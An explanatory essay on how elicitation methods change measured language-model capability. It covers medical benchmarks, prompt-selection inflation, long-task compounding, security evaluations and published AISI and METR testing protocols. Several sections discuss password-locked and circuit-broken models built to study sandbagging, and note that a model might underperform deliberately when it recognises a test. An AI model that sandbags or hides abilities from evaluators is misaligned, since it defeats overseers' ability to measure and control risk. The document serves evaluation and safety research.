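A multiple-choice question lets a candidate eliminate bad options and recognise a good one. GPT-4 did this in March 2023 on some questions that included pictures it never received. Researchers have since altered medical questions to see how much models depend on this help from the answer options.

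In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Bedi, Jiang and colleagues replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct for 68 of them. Six models answered both versions of those 68 questions, prompted to reason step by step.

| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop in points |
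| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini (reasoning model) | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o | 85.3% to 92.6% | 48.5% to 61.8% | 26.5 to 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

In the question about the smoker, this change would remove timolol from the list. A candidate who knows that a beta blocker caused the breathlessness can reject the other three drugs, but a candidate who only looks for the most plausible option will probably pick one of them.

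Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models rely on familiar answer patterns more than their scores suggest. The size of the drops supports this, but there are other possible explanations. Exam questions often ask for the most likely answer, so a model may treat the task as choosing the best option listed. It may also have learned that "none of the above" is seldom right. The study had no human comparison group. It also didn't include questions where "none of the above" was offered but wrong, which would have shown whether models avoid that option in general.

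The models may also be under-elicited on the altered questions. The researchers used one style of prompt with no solved examples, so the models never saw a case where rejecting every option was correct. The two reasoning models lost the least, which suggests that longer reasoning recovers some of the loss. DeepSeek-R1's drop is only six questions, so its exact size means little.

Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the options entirely and had the judge compare each written answer with the key. Average accuracy across the twelve models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Some of this fall is just the loss of lucky guesses. A model that knows the answer to 50.9% of four-option questions and guesses blindly on the rest would score

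50.9% + 49.1% / 4 = 63.2%

so blind guessing could explain about 12 of the 31 points. The other 19 points may come from recognising and eliminating options, but some questions also make little sense without their options. One MedMCQA question asks for "the true statement" about a particular milk tooth, and there are many true statements about it.

The models may also have reasoned less when they had no options. The two versions of MedGemma, Google's family of models with medical training, had the largest drops, at 40.0 and 37.6 points. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that medical training makes models depend more on the options. However, according to their cost records, the larger MedGemma used about 1,600 tokens per question with options and about 180 without, counting both the prompt and the reply. Longer prompts may explain part of the difference, but 180 tokens leaves little room for reasoning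 after the question itself. Part of the larger model's drop may therefore come from weaker elicitation.

Questions about images allow a stricter test. Some questions in *MedVH*, a benchmark for models that accept medical images, are about a finding that isn't in the picture. A model that answers from general knowledge instead of the picture will miss the contradiction.

Exam technique could account for some of Medprompt's gain. In its explanation about the marathon runner's ribs, GPT-4 chooses the closest fit among the listed muscles, which demonstrates exam technique as well as anatomy. But shuffling the options removes a bias that comes from the multiple-choice format. A tester could check whether exam technique matters by running the plain prompt and Medprompt on the same questions without options. If the gain stayed near 6 points, exam technique would be a poor explanation for it.

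### Errors in the answer key

Wrong answers in the key limit how high a model can score. Let q be the share of questions with a faulty key, a the model's accuracy on the sound questions, and b the rate at which it happens to match a faulty key. Then

score = (1 − q) × a + q × b

If 4% of the answers in the exam's key are wrong, a model that gets every other question right and matches a quarter of the wrong answers by chance scores 97%. A score well above that would be suspicious, because the easiest way to match a wrong answer is to have memorised it.

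Nobody knows q precisely for MedQA. The o1 paper cites an analysis that Google researchers published with their medical model Med-Gemini, which found that a small but notable portion of the questions had labelling errors, missing information or ambiguities. Recent scores are consistent with a limit in the nineties. The best two models that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested in September 2026 scored 94.7%, slightly below o1-preview's 2024 score. Yet only 12 of the 1,273 MedQA questions were missed by all twelve of their models, so few questions are impossible to get right, though on an ambiguous question some models will agree with the answer key and others won't.

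Across all four of Nananukul and Kejriwal's benchmarks, which also include PubMedQA, all twelve models missed the same 107 questions. On 94 of those, at least eight models chose the same answer, which the key counts as wrong. Nananukul and Kejriwal had Claude Opus 5.5 audit the keys, with a second review that tried to defend each one. The audit flagged 65 of the 107 keys, rating 18 as wrong, 1 as outdated, 24 as ambiguous and 22 as having an equally good alternative answer. It also flagged the keys for 60 of 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed, but none of the keys for 60 questions that every model had answered correctly.

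No clinician has confirmed these judgments, and models trained on similar text can make the same mistake. Removing the 125 disputed questions raised every model's score by two to three points and barely changed the ranking.

Faulty answer keys can also make elicitation look less effective than it is. Medprompt cut GPT-4's error rate on MedQA by 39%, from 16.1% to 9.8%. If 3% of the questions had faulty keys and GPT-4 was marked wrong on all of them under either prompt, its real errors would have fallen by 48%, from 13.1% to 6.8% of the test.

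### What people get from the same models

A medical exam question already contains the relevant facts. The question about the smoker mentions that she started eyedrops three days earlier, while a real patient might only complain of getting out of breath on the stairs. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that tests on prewritten cases skip the stage of working out what the problem is and which details matter. In an older outpatient study that the paper cites, the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking the patient's history matched the final one in 66 of 80 new patients.

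A team led from Oxford tested what happens when members of the public have to describe the case themselves. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. The study ran as follows:

1. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and agreed on the right level of care for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.
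2. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions relevant to each scenario.
3. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home.
4. Each participant read up to two scenarios, chose a level of care and named the conditions behind that choice. This gave 600 responses per group.
5. The researchers also gave the scenarios and questions directly to the models.

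| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Participants using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group, who mostly used search engines or trusted health websites, did no worse than the participants with a model at choosing the level of care, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

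The transcripts show that the advantage disappeared in two stages. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, well below their results with the full scenario. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important information, and the participant added symptoms later in only 7 of those. Second, many participants did not use the right suggestion when they got one. The models named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and participants had trouble picking out the correct ones.

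The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The scoring may exaggerate the difference between models and people. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, so longer answers had more chances to match, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. Participants were also imagining their symptoms, and were paid £2.25 to take part. But this doesn't explain why people given a model named relevant conditions less often than people without one.

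Bean and colleagues also checked whether a benchmark would have predicted the result. They gave the models 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, with five examples in the prompt. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario, while people using it scored below 20% on the scenario itself. They also replaced the participants with GPT-4o playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but their results for each scenario did not predict which conditions real people would identify.

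Work psychologists distinguish maximum performance, how well people do when trying their hardest on a short test, from typical performance, how well they do on an ordinary day. Capability, defined as the highest S(m, e) within a budget, is a kind of maximum performance. In a user study, each message a participant writes is also a form of elicitation, usually a poor one. The study therefore comes closer to averaging over the elicitation people really use, and it also measures what they do with the replies. The 94.9% is the better guide to what a skilled person could get from these models, but a health service deciding whether to recommend a chatbot to patients needs the lower figures.

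Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, before most people had access to reasoning models, and no replication with newer models seems to have appeared by autumn 2026. The closest recent study, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested a newer system without human users. It used 60 written cases based on 30 scenarios, half of them with laboratory results and other measurements. According to *CARE-Bench* (2026), ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could manage at home. The system therefore still had difficulty judging how urgently someone needed care, even when it received a complete written case.

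People with medical training may get much more from a model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model named the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without one. Medical students know which symptoms to mention and can judge a list of suggestions. Oxford's participants lost most of the models' advantage at those two steps.

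Better elicitation might help other users with the first step. A developer could have the model interview the patient before suggesting anything, as a doctor would. Researchers could measure how much of the loss comes from missing information by repeating the Oxford study with one group using an ordinary chatbot and another using one that asks questions first.

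## Why under-elicitation biases capability estimates

Participants in the Oxford study got much less out of GPT-4o than the researchers did, partly because their messages left out important details. Professional testers write better prompts, but they also see only the abilities their prompts elicit, and they can't try every prompt. Their estimates therefore tend to be too low, and a small shortfall can become large on long tasks.

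### The highest score among the prompts somebody tried

Let E be the set of all elicitations that fit within the budget B, and let T be the ones that a tester actually tries. The capability C(m, B) is the highest score over E, while the tester's estimate is the highest score over T. Everything in T is also in E, so

highest S(m, e) over T ≤ highest S(m, e) over E = C(m, B)

If scores had no noise, the estimate would be exact when T included the best elicitation and too low otherwise. Averaging many testers' estimates wouldn't remove this bias, because no estimate would be too high to offset the low ones. Taking the highest estimate would reduce it.

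The same asymmetry makes a failure weaker evidence than a success. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say that a model has a capability if some "reasonable" prompt brings it out, meaning a prompt that doesn't itself supply the capability. For translating French words, a prompt that tells the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English dictionary is not. One reasonable prompt that works shows that the capability exists, but a tester would have to rule out every reasonable prompt to show that it doesn't.

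A failure is still some evidence, and its strength depends on how good the elicitation was. Suppose a tester thinks it 50% likely that a model can do a task, and the tester's methods would reveal the ability 60% of the time if it existed. After a failure, the probability that the model can do the task is

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.29

If the methods would reveal the ability 95% of the time, the same failure lowers the probability to 0.05. A success raises the probability to 1 in both cases, as long as the model can't pass by luck.

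### Choosing the best of many noisy scores

Real scores are noisy, so reporting the best of several can also make an estimate too high, as it may have done for Med-PaLM 2. If k prompts all have the same true accuracy p on a test of n questions, the highest of the k scores will on average be about

p + a(k) × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here a(k) is the average value of the largest of k random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 0.85 for three draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

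If a tester tries ten prompts, each with a true accuracy of 90%, on a test of 255 questions (about the number of MedQA questions that Nori and colleagues held out when they designed Medprompt), each score has a standard error of 1.88 percentage points. The best of the ten scores will on average be 1.54 standard errors too high, or about 2.9 points. The tester would then report almost 93% for a prompt whose true accuracy is 90%.

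| Equally good prompts | Inflation with 255 questions | Inflation with 1,273 questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1.6 points | 0.7 points |
| 10 | 2.9 points | 1.3 points |
| 100 | 4.7 points | 2.1 points |

These figures assume that the prompts' errors are independent, but the errors are correlated when all the prompts are tested on the same questions. If r is the correlation between the scores of any two prompts, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − r). With r = 0.75, the 2.9 points become about 1.4.

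Statisticians call this inflation the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured it in systems that write several versions of a prompt and keep the one with the best score. The researchers compared scores on the questions used to choose the prompt with scores on up to 600 other questions, and the inflation was about as large as expected from the noise.

*One prompt is not enough* (2026) examined embedding models and found that most developers publish scores above their model's median across plausible prompts. The paper calls this "prompt hacking" and notes that it needn't be intentional, since a developer may just report the score from the prompt that worked best during development. That prompt may also be better than average, so the difference isn't necessarily all due to luck.

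Scoring the chosen prompt on a fresh held-out set removes the inflation, because luck on the questions used to choose the prompt doesn't carry over to new ones. The held-out score is, on average, the prompt's true score, which can't exceed C(m, B), so any remaining bias is downward. The held-out set works only once, because a tester who then tries another prompt on it is selecting again.

In ordinary machine learning, a held-out set also guards against a model that has memorised its training data. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that prompting doesn't change the model's weights, so here the held-out set is needed only because of the selection. Two other papers test statistical corrections for selection. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) repeatedly splits benchmarks into halves, picks leading models on one half and scores them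 on the other. Its leaderboard correction removed most of the winner's bias. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026), a method that combines held-out questions with resampling was off by less than 0.1 points on mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro.

On MedQA, choosing the best of ten prompts on the full test set would inflate the score by at most about 1.3 points, whereas a plain five-example prompt left an elicitation gap of about 6.3 points for GPT-4. A longer test reduces the inflation but not the elicitation gap, because running the same poor prompt on more questions only measures its low score more precisely.

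### Small gaps on long tasks

A gap of 5 points matters much more when a model has to get many steps right in a row than on an exam, where each question counts separately. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and any failure ruins the task, the probability of completing n steps is pⁿ. With 20 steps, raising p from 90% to 95% raises the success rate from 12% to 36%.

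| Success on each step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |

If a model succeeds at each step of a task independently with probability p, the number of steps it can complete half the time is log 0.5 / log p. This is about 6.6 steps when p is 90% and 13.5 when p is 95%, so halving the failure rate on each step roughly doubles the length of task the model can complete half the time.

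Real tasks are less strict. An agent may detect a failed step and retry it. If it always detects failures, one retry per step raises the per-step success rate from 90% to 99% and the 20-step success rate to 82%. A harness that cuts off retries can therefore hide most of an agent's ability. The steps may also depend on each other. If a model can handle 90% of computer systems perfectly and the rest not at all, it will succeed 90% of the time however many steps there are.

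Suppose a company restricts any model that completes a certain dangerous 20-step task in at least 20% of attempts. In its tests, a model succeeds at each step 90% of the time and completes the whole task 12% of the time, so the company releases it. Six months later, a user builds a harness that raises the success rate per step to 95%, and the same weights complete the task 36% of the time. The testers measured S(m, e) correctly for their harness, but the company treated the result as if it were C(m, B). The company can retest and restrict the model if it runs only on the company's servers, but it can't take back copies of the weights if it has published them.

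AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security firm Irregular, gives a similar example. A model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens per attempt might reach 30% with 50 million, which could put it over a risk threshold.

To allow for this, Davidson, Denain and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer" in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). Developers would treat a measured capability as a lower bound and take precautions before it reaches the level they consider dangerous. The paper cites Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts.

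The compounding example shows how large a buffer might have to be. A 20% success rate on a 20-step task corresponds to 92.3% per step. If better elicitation might later halve the failures on each step, the company would have to act at 84.5% per step, when the model completes the whole task only 3.5% of the time. To rule out a 3.5% success rate with 95% confidence, testers would need about 85 attempts with no successes.

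### Tests on models with a known hidden skill

For an ordinary model, nobody knows C(m, B), so nobody can measure how much of it a particular method misses. Greenblatt and colleagues got around this by building "password-locked" models with abilities that the researchers had hidden themselves:

1. They took a fairly capable model, such as a DeepSeek coding model with 7 billion parameters, and in most cases trained it to do better on the task.
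2. They collected poor answers to the same kind of problems from a much weaker model, such as Pythia-1B.
3. They fine-tuned the capable model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate the weak model when it didn't.
4. They tried to restore the good answers without using the password, and compared the result with the model's score when it did receive the password.

The researchers did this for programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions from MMLU and explanations of bugs in code. Fine-tuning worked very well when they had good examples to train on. On tasks with long answers, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while MMLU took a few hundred. The scores came close to those with the password, except on the bug explanations. Training on one group of problems also tended to unlock the others, even when each group had its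 own password.

Poor examples recovered less of the locked models' hidden ability. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from Llama 7B, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often stayed well below their hidden ability, however many examples they saw. This matters if a model is better at a task than anyone who can demonstrate it. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to grade answers. It recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and bug explanations but did worse on mathematics, where the locked model produced too few correct solutions to reward.

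That study's locked models were not designed to resist clever prompts. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) built a more resistant version using circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal activations on the hidden task unless the password is present. On multiple-choice questions, prompting still recovered the hidden ability of both versions. Steering, which adds a vector to the activations while the model runs, did not. On programming, only fine-tuning unlocked the circuit-broken model. The researchers recommend fine-tuning as the main method when testers have the necessary access.

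A later study of the same two kinds of lock gives less support to fine-tuning. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compared several methods on two versions of Mistral, an open model:

| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
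| Writing the start of the model's reply | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Adding random noise to the weights | 15.6% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Light fine-tuning (LoRA) | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |

Prompting with five examples worked much better than fine-tuning on the password-locked models. It worked much worse on the circuit-broken base model, where a tester who used only this method would have reported 26.8% instead of at least 60.8%. Fine-tuning was also unreliable. On the password-locked base model, full fine-tuning had a standard deviation of 17 points over five trials. The paper's own method, which intervenes on attention heads, came closer to the best result on all four models (39% to 57%), but it wasn't the best on every one. These results support trying several methods and taking the highest score, as the definition of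 capability requires.

Steering may have improved since *The Elicitation Game*. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) presents a newer version that, according to its title, works as well as fine-tuning. Its main experiments find the steering direction by comparing activations with and without the password, but a tester facing an ordinary model has no password. In an extra check on a coding model, the method recovered 82% of the hidden performance. The paper treats this result as only indicative because it comes from a single run and the model's text became less fluent.

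It isn't clear how well this carries over to ordinary under-elicitation. A password turns good answers on and off, and the training that installs it keeps those answers easy to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that naturally hidden abilities may be less prominent inside a model and so harder to recover. In a small experiment, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked by fine-tuning.

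Ordinary elicitation gaps also tend to have causes other than a missing cue. GPT-4 did worse on MedQA in March 2023 partly because it had no room to write out its reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra did worse on ARC-AGI-3 when its harness discarded its earlier reasoning. A few training examples would not have fixed either problem. So the password tests are good evidence about whether a method can recover an ability hidden by one missing cue, but much weaker evidence about gains from tools, memory or longer runs.

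### How large the gap has been

Davidson and colleagues made an early attempt to compare the gains from many methods. They reviewed fourteen techniques that developers could apply after a model's main training, from few-shot prompts to agent scaffolds. Five points on one benchmark may be harder to gain than ten on another, so they converted each gain into training compute:

compute-equivalent gain = K′ / K

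K is the compute used to train the model, and K′ is the compute that would produce the same score without the technique. For example, one way of training a verifier raised a mathematics score by 8 points, while 200 times as much training compute raised it by 20. If the score grows with the logarithm of compute, matching the 8-point gain would take 200^(8/20), or about 8, times the training compute.

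Most of the techniques improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would. Chain of thought was estimated to match more than a 9-fold increase on many benchmarks, and few-shot prompting more than a 26-fold increase on SuperGLUE, a language benchmark. Fine-tuning, where a technique needed it, typically took less than 1% of the compute used for the original training, although some techniques made a model use up to 100 times as much compute to run.

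Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments themselves, and they acknowledge the measure's weaknesses. Researchers who introduce a technique tend to test it where it does well. A high figure can also mean that extra training hardly helps on that benchmark. The estimate for fine-tuning and voting on the MATH benchmark was 1.2 million, and Davidson and colleagues concede that some of their figures look implausibly high. The estimates are also dated, since o1-preview and later models reason by default and gain less from being prompted to.

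Computer security provides more direct comparisons. Researchers often test agents with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the contestant breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string called a flag. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, list several published security results that other teams later overturned:

| Test | First result | After better elicitation |
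| --- | --- | --- |
| CyberSecEval 2, buffer overflows | 5% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, advanced memory corruption | 24% | 76% |
| InterCode-CTF | up to 40% | 92% |

Google's Project Zero made the first two improvements with fairly simple changes to the agent, and the third took another team five weeks. The InterCode comparison may overstate the effect, though. Petrov and Volkov associate both figures with GPT-4o, but the 40% comes from a 2023 paper and OpenAI didn't release GPT-4o until May 2024. As with Medprompt, some of the gain may come from a newer model.

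Petrov and Volkov, who work at Palisade Research, also invited outside teams to enter agents in two competitions in March 2025. For the first, they chose 20 challenges and expected their own agent to solve about half, based on its results on older tasks. It solved 14, and four other agents each solved 19. The developer of one of those four had spent 17 hours on it, while another team had spent about 500. In the second competition, a Palisade agent that had solved 19 of 20 challenges the week before solved only 5 of 62, because about two thirds of the challenges required connecting to outside machines and its harness wasn't built to do that. The best entry solved 20. Testing only Palisade's agent would have put AI's success rate at 8% instead of 32%, though the teams may also have used different models.

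More recent work measures the effect of the token budget. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic far more tokens than usual, summaries of earlier work when the context filled up, and repeated chances to submit an answer. They then compared the scores at the usual budget and at the larger one:

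| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
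| HealthBench Hard (health conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gap ranges from almost nothing to about 12 points, depending partly on the tester's baseline budget. The two software benchmarks gained little because their usual budgets were already large. With a baseline of 1 million tokens instead, increasing the budget to 10 million raised performance on software tasks by about 25%, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*.

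Some of these gains overstate capability. The team counted an attempt as successful if any of its submissions was correct. This measures coverage, and picking out the correct submission requires the answer key. Scoring only the first or last submission gave lower results on most benchmarks. In half of the runs, the model also learned after each submission whether it was right, which raised the gain on Humanity's Last Exam from 8.3 points to 15.5. An exam candidate wouldn't get that feedback, but a hacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked. The FrontierMath gain of 11.7 points is also uncertain because the test had only 12 problems, which makes the gain less than a problem and a half.

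The effect is larger in AISI's security tests. AISI estimates an 80% time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person would take) that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best current models, this horizon rises from roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task to roughly 14 hours with 50 million. Agents need more tokens for tasks that take people longer, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. For example, AISI estimates that a simulated network attack called The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

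Under-elicitation also distorts comparisons between models, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. AISI found that the trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A tester who keeps the smaller budget will therefore underestimate both the newest models and the rate of progress.

Even the larger budgets may be too small. In AISI's first evaluation of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, performance was still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens, so the result is a lower bound. McFadyen and colleagues report that a later version of the model leveled off within that limit on The Last Ones, at a high score below the maximum.

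Evaluators can also overestimate the effect of under-elicitation. *CTFusion* (2026) found that agents solved about twice as many challenges on an old public benchmark as in live competitions, partly because agents with a search tool often found published solutions and sometimes copied the flag from them. Adding web search on an old benchmark could therefore look like better elicitation when it only gives the agent access to the answers.

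### When elicitation can bound risk

A test gives a lower bound on what a model can do, but a developer deciding whether to release the model wants an upper bound on the harm it could cause. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out what the developer would have to show to derive that upper bound from test results.

For misuse by people, the developer can replace the attackers with a red team, a group of testers who try to misuse the model themselves. Let U be the set of elicitations that real attackers could find and afford. The red team's result is an upper bound on what the attackers could achieve if

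highest S(m, e) over T ≥ highest S(m, e) over U

The red team only needs to find an elicitation in E that is at least as good as the best one in U. Redwood gives the example of 100 full-time contractors who stand in for lone-wolf terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber the terrorists and have more skill, so it's reasonable to think they would find any elicitation the terrorists could.

U grows as researchers publish better methods, and Redwood doubts that any red team could substitute for the whole research community. But the red team can read the same publications as the attackers, so the developer can repeat the evaluation as methods improve. This works only while the model stays on the developer's servers, because once the weights are public, the developer can't remove a danger that a later test reveals.

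Even a skilled red team may underestimate a model that has learned to avoid harmful tasks, or to write what an average person would write instead of its best answer. Fine-tuning on the dangerous task can correct this if the model underperforms on the training tasks in the same way as on the test tasks, and if the training penalises that underperformance and succeeds in removing it. A model might also underperform deliberately when it recognises a test, which would make a failure even weaker evidence that it lacks the capability.

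These conditions can easily fail. If a developer has ten dangerous tasks and trains on five, the model may underperform on only one, and that one may be among the five left for testing. Human demonstrations may also teach a worse strategy than the model would find on its own. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts, so training them to work like the experts might lower their results. In the experiment with Llama 7B's answers, models trained on mediocre examples stayed below their hidden ability, which supports this concern.

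Some people will object that no realistic user searches endlessly for a better prompt, and that if a better prompt might always exist, a model's failure on a test could never show that it is safe. The Oxford study found that most people never come close to a model's best performance, which is a good argument against using the highest possible score to predict what ordinary users will get.

It is less convincing as a reason to stop at a default evaluation, because many of the gains described above fall within U's limits. In AISI's March 2026 tests, a run with up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At $10 a run, an attacker who can keep trying would pay about $83 per success at a 12% success rate and $28 at 36%, so even the lower rate might not stop them. Once somebody has published a good method, others can also copy it without the skill needed to find it.

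McFadyen and colleagues therefore want evaluators to measure performance over a wide range of budgets. Results at large budgets indicate what well-funded groups could do, and results at small budgets indicate what almost anyone could do. Testers can then find that a model is "below threshold" for a particular kind of attacker with a particular budget, and they can defend that finding without having tried every possible prompt.

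## Elicitation standards and reporting in capability evaluations

Evaluators can't try every prompt, but they can follow a procedure that makes a large elicitation gap less likely and lets outsiders judge how large it might be. AISI and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do on their own, have each published such a procedure. The European Union has also included elicitation in a code of practice for AI developers. Academic researchers publish thousands of tests of language models, but a 2026 audit found that very few of their papers fully describe the elicitation.

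### Planning the search for a better prompt

Under AISI's protocol, researchers treat elicitation as an experiment. They first choose a baseline, decide what kind of analysis to do, and run a small pilot study. They also report changes that didn't help, mainly so that colleagues don't repeat them. These records help readers judge a low score, because a model that still scores 60% after its testers have tried forty ideas is probably closer to its limit than one whose testers tried two.

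More detailed advice comes from a group of government bodies representing nine countries and the European Union, in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It builds on AISI's protocol and suggests dividing a benchmark into three sets with no questions in common:

| Set | Suggested size | Use |
| --- | --- | --- |
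| Exploratory | 2 to 5 questions | trying things out by hand |
| Tuning | 70% to 80% of questions | comparing prompts and settings |
| Evaluation | 20% to 30% of questions | the final score only |

These percentages would leave about 320 of MedQA's 1,273 test questions for the final score. At a score of 90%, the margin of error would grow from 1.6 points to 3.3. A tester would do better to tune on MedQA's separate training questions and keep the whole test set for the final run. The guidance allows this, calling the percentages a rule of thumb and noting that the absolute size of each set usually matters more.

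Evaluators should also record what they changed in each iteration, why, and how the score moved. The settings to report include temperature, reasoning effort, the number of attempts, the rule for combining them, and whether the model's safeguards were on. Evaluators should also name the company that ran the model, because two providers can serve the same open model with different context lengths or numerical precision, which changes its capabilities. Comparing a small trial run with the developer's published score helps catch a badly served model.

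The International Network also recommends preregistration, in which researchers agree on their experiments and draft the report of results before they get access to the model. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for preregistering and reporting AI evaluations. Two of the paper's ten authors work at the European Commission's AI Office. Testers can fix the budget, the stopping rule and the final test in advance, even though they can't specify the best prompt before searching for it. This prevents them from ending the search when the score suits them.

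### Sorting failures into fixable and real

A model can fail a task because it lacks the ability or because of something trivial, such as a bug that cuts off the instructions. METR (2024) proposed a procedure for telling these apart:

1. Testers give the model basic fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools, along with the best scaffold and tools available.
2. They run it on a set of development tasks, read the failures and try to fix the causes.
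3. They stop once they have dealt with every trivial failure and every other major type. They can also stop after fixing the five most important causes if new types of failure keep appearing.
4. They run the finished agent on separate test tasks, read every failed run and correct only certain kinds of failure.
5. They check the results for warning signs and write a report.

Step 4 depends on how the testers classify each failure:

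| Type of failure | Example | What testers do on the test tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spurious | the model refuses on ethical grounds, or a bug cuts off its instructions | rerun the task, repair the run and continue, or count it as a success |
| Real | the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | leave it as a failure |
| Tradeoff | the model checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | correct it, or leave it if they already tried to fix the problem in development |

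A failure is spurious if a simple fix works on nearly all tasks, and a tradeoff if the fix helps on some tasks but may do harm on others. GPT-4's worse performance on MedQA in March 2023, when it could reply with only one token, was probably spurious, because letting a model write out its reasoning is easy and rarely does much harm. The harness that dropped GPT-5.6 Sol's earlier reasoning is closer to a tradeoff. METR counts information lost by shortening a transcript as a tradeoff, since an agent on a long task has to drop some information.

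The three ways of handling a spurious failure can give very different scores. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks, succeeds on four, really fails three and refuses three. Its raw score is 40%. If the testers remove the refusals and rerun those tasks, and the agent succeeds at the same rate as on the first seven, it scores about 57%. If they count the refusals as successes, it scores 70%. The last method takes little work and is cautious, but it credits the model with tasks it might have failed anyway. Readers therefore need to know which method the testers used.

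Testers can also manipulate the score through how they sort failures, and METR's safeguards mostly target attempts to lower it. If the total falls after testers exclude or rerun some runs, METR treats this as evidence of gaming. Testers may discard a high score as memorised only with specific evidence, such as long verbatim quotes from a published solution. A development score far above the test score suggests overfitting, and failures on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation. Scores that vary widely across runs of the same task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of ten, suggest a problem with the task or the agent.

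At the end, the testers declare that they know of no easy method that would predictably produce a large gain in the model's performance. METR doesn't expect them to rule out every possibility, since a team that tried 100 strategies might find one that worked. Ideally, another team then tries to beat their score. METR also suggests running the procedure on a password-locked model to see whether it recovers the hidden ability.

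METR described these recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed by experiment that the types of failure are distinct. Sorting failures into these types depends on judgment, and a developer testing its own model has an interest in the outcome. The procedure is more trustworthy if an outside reviewer reads the transcripts, as METR suggests.

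### How much effort is enough

Testers also need a standard for how much effort to put into elicitation. METR's guide to testing autonomous agents uses roughly a month's work by a small team as its yardstick. AISI looks at who might misuse the model. Attackers differ in their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and the computing power available to them, so testers can vary their methods to represent different attackers.

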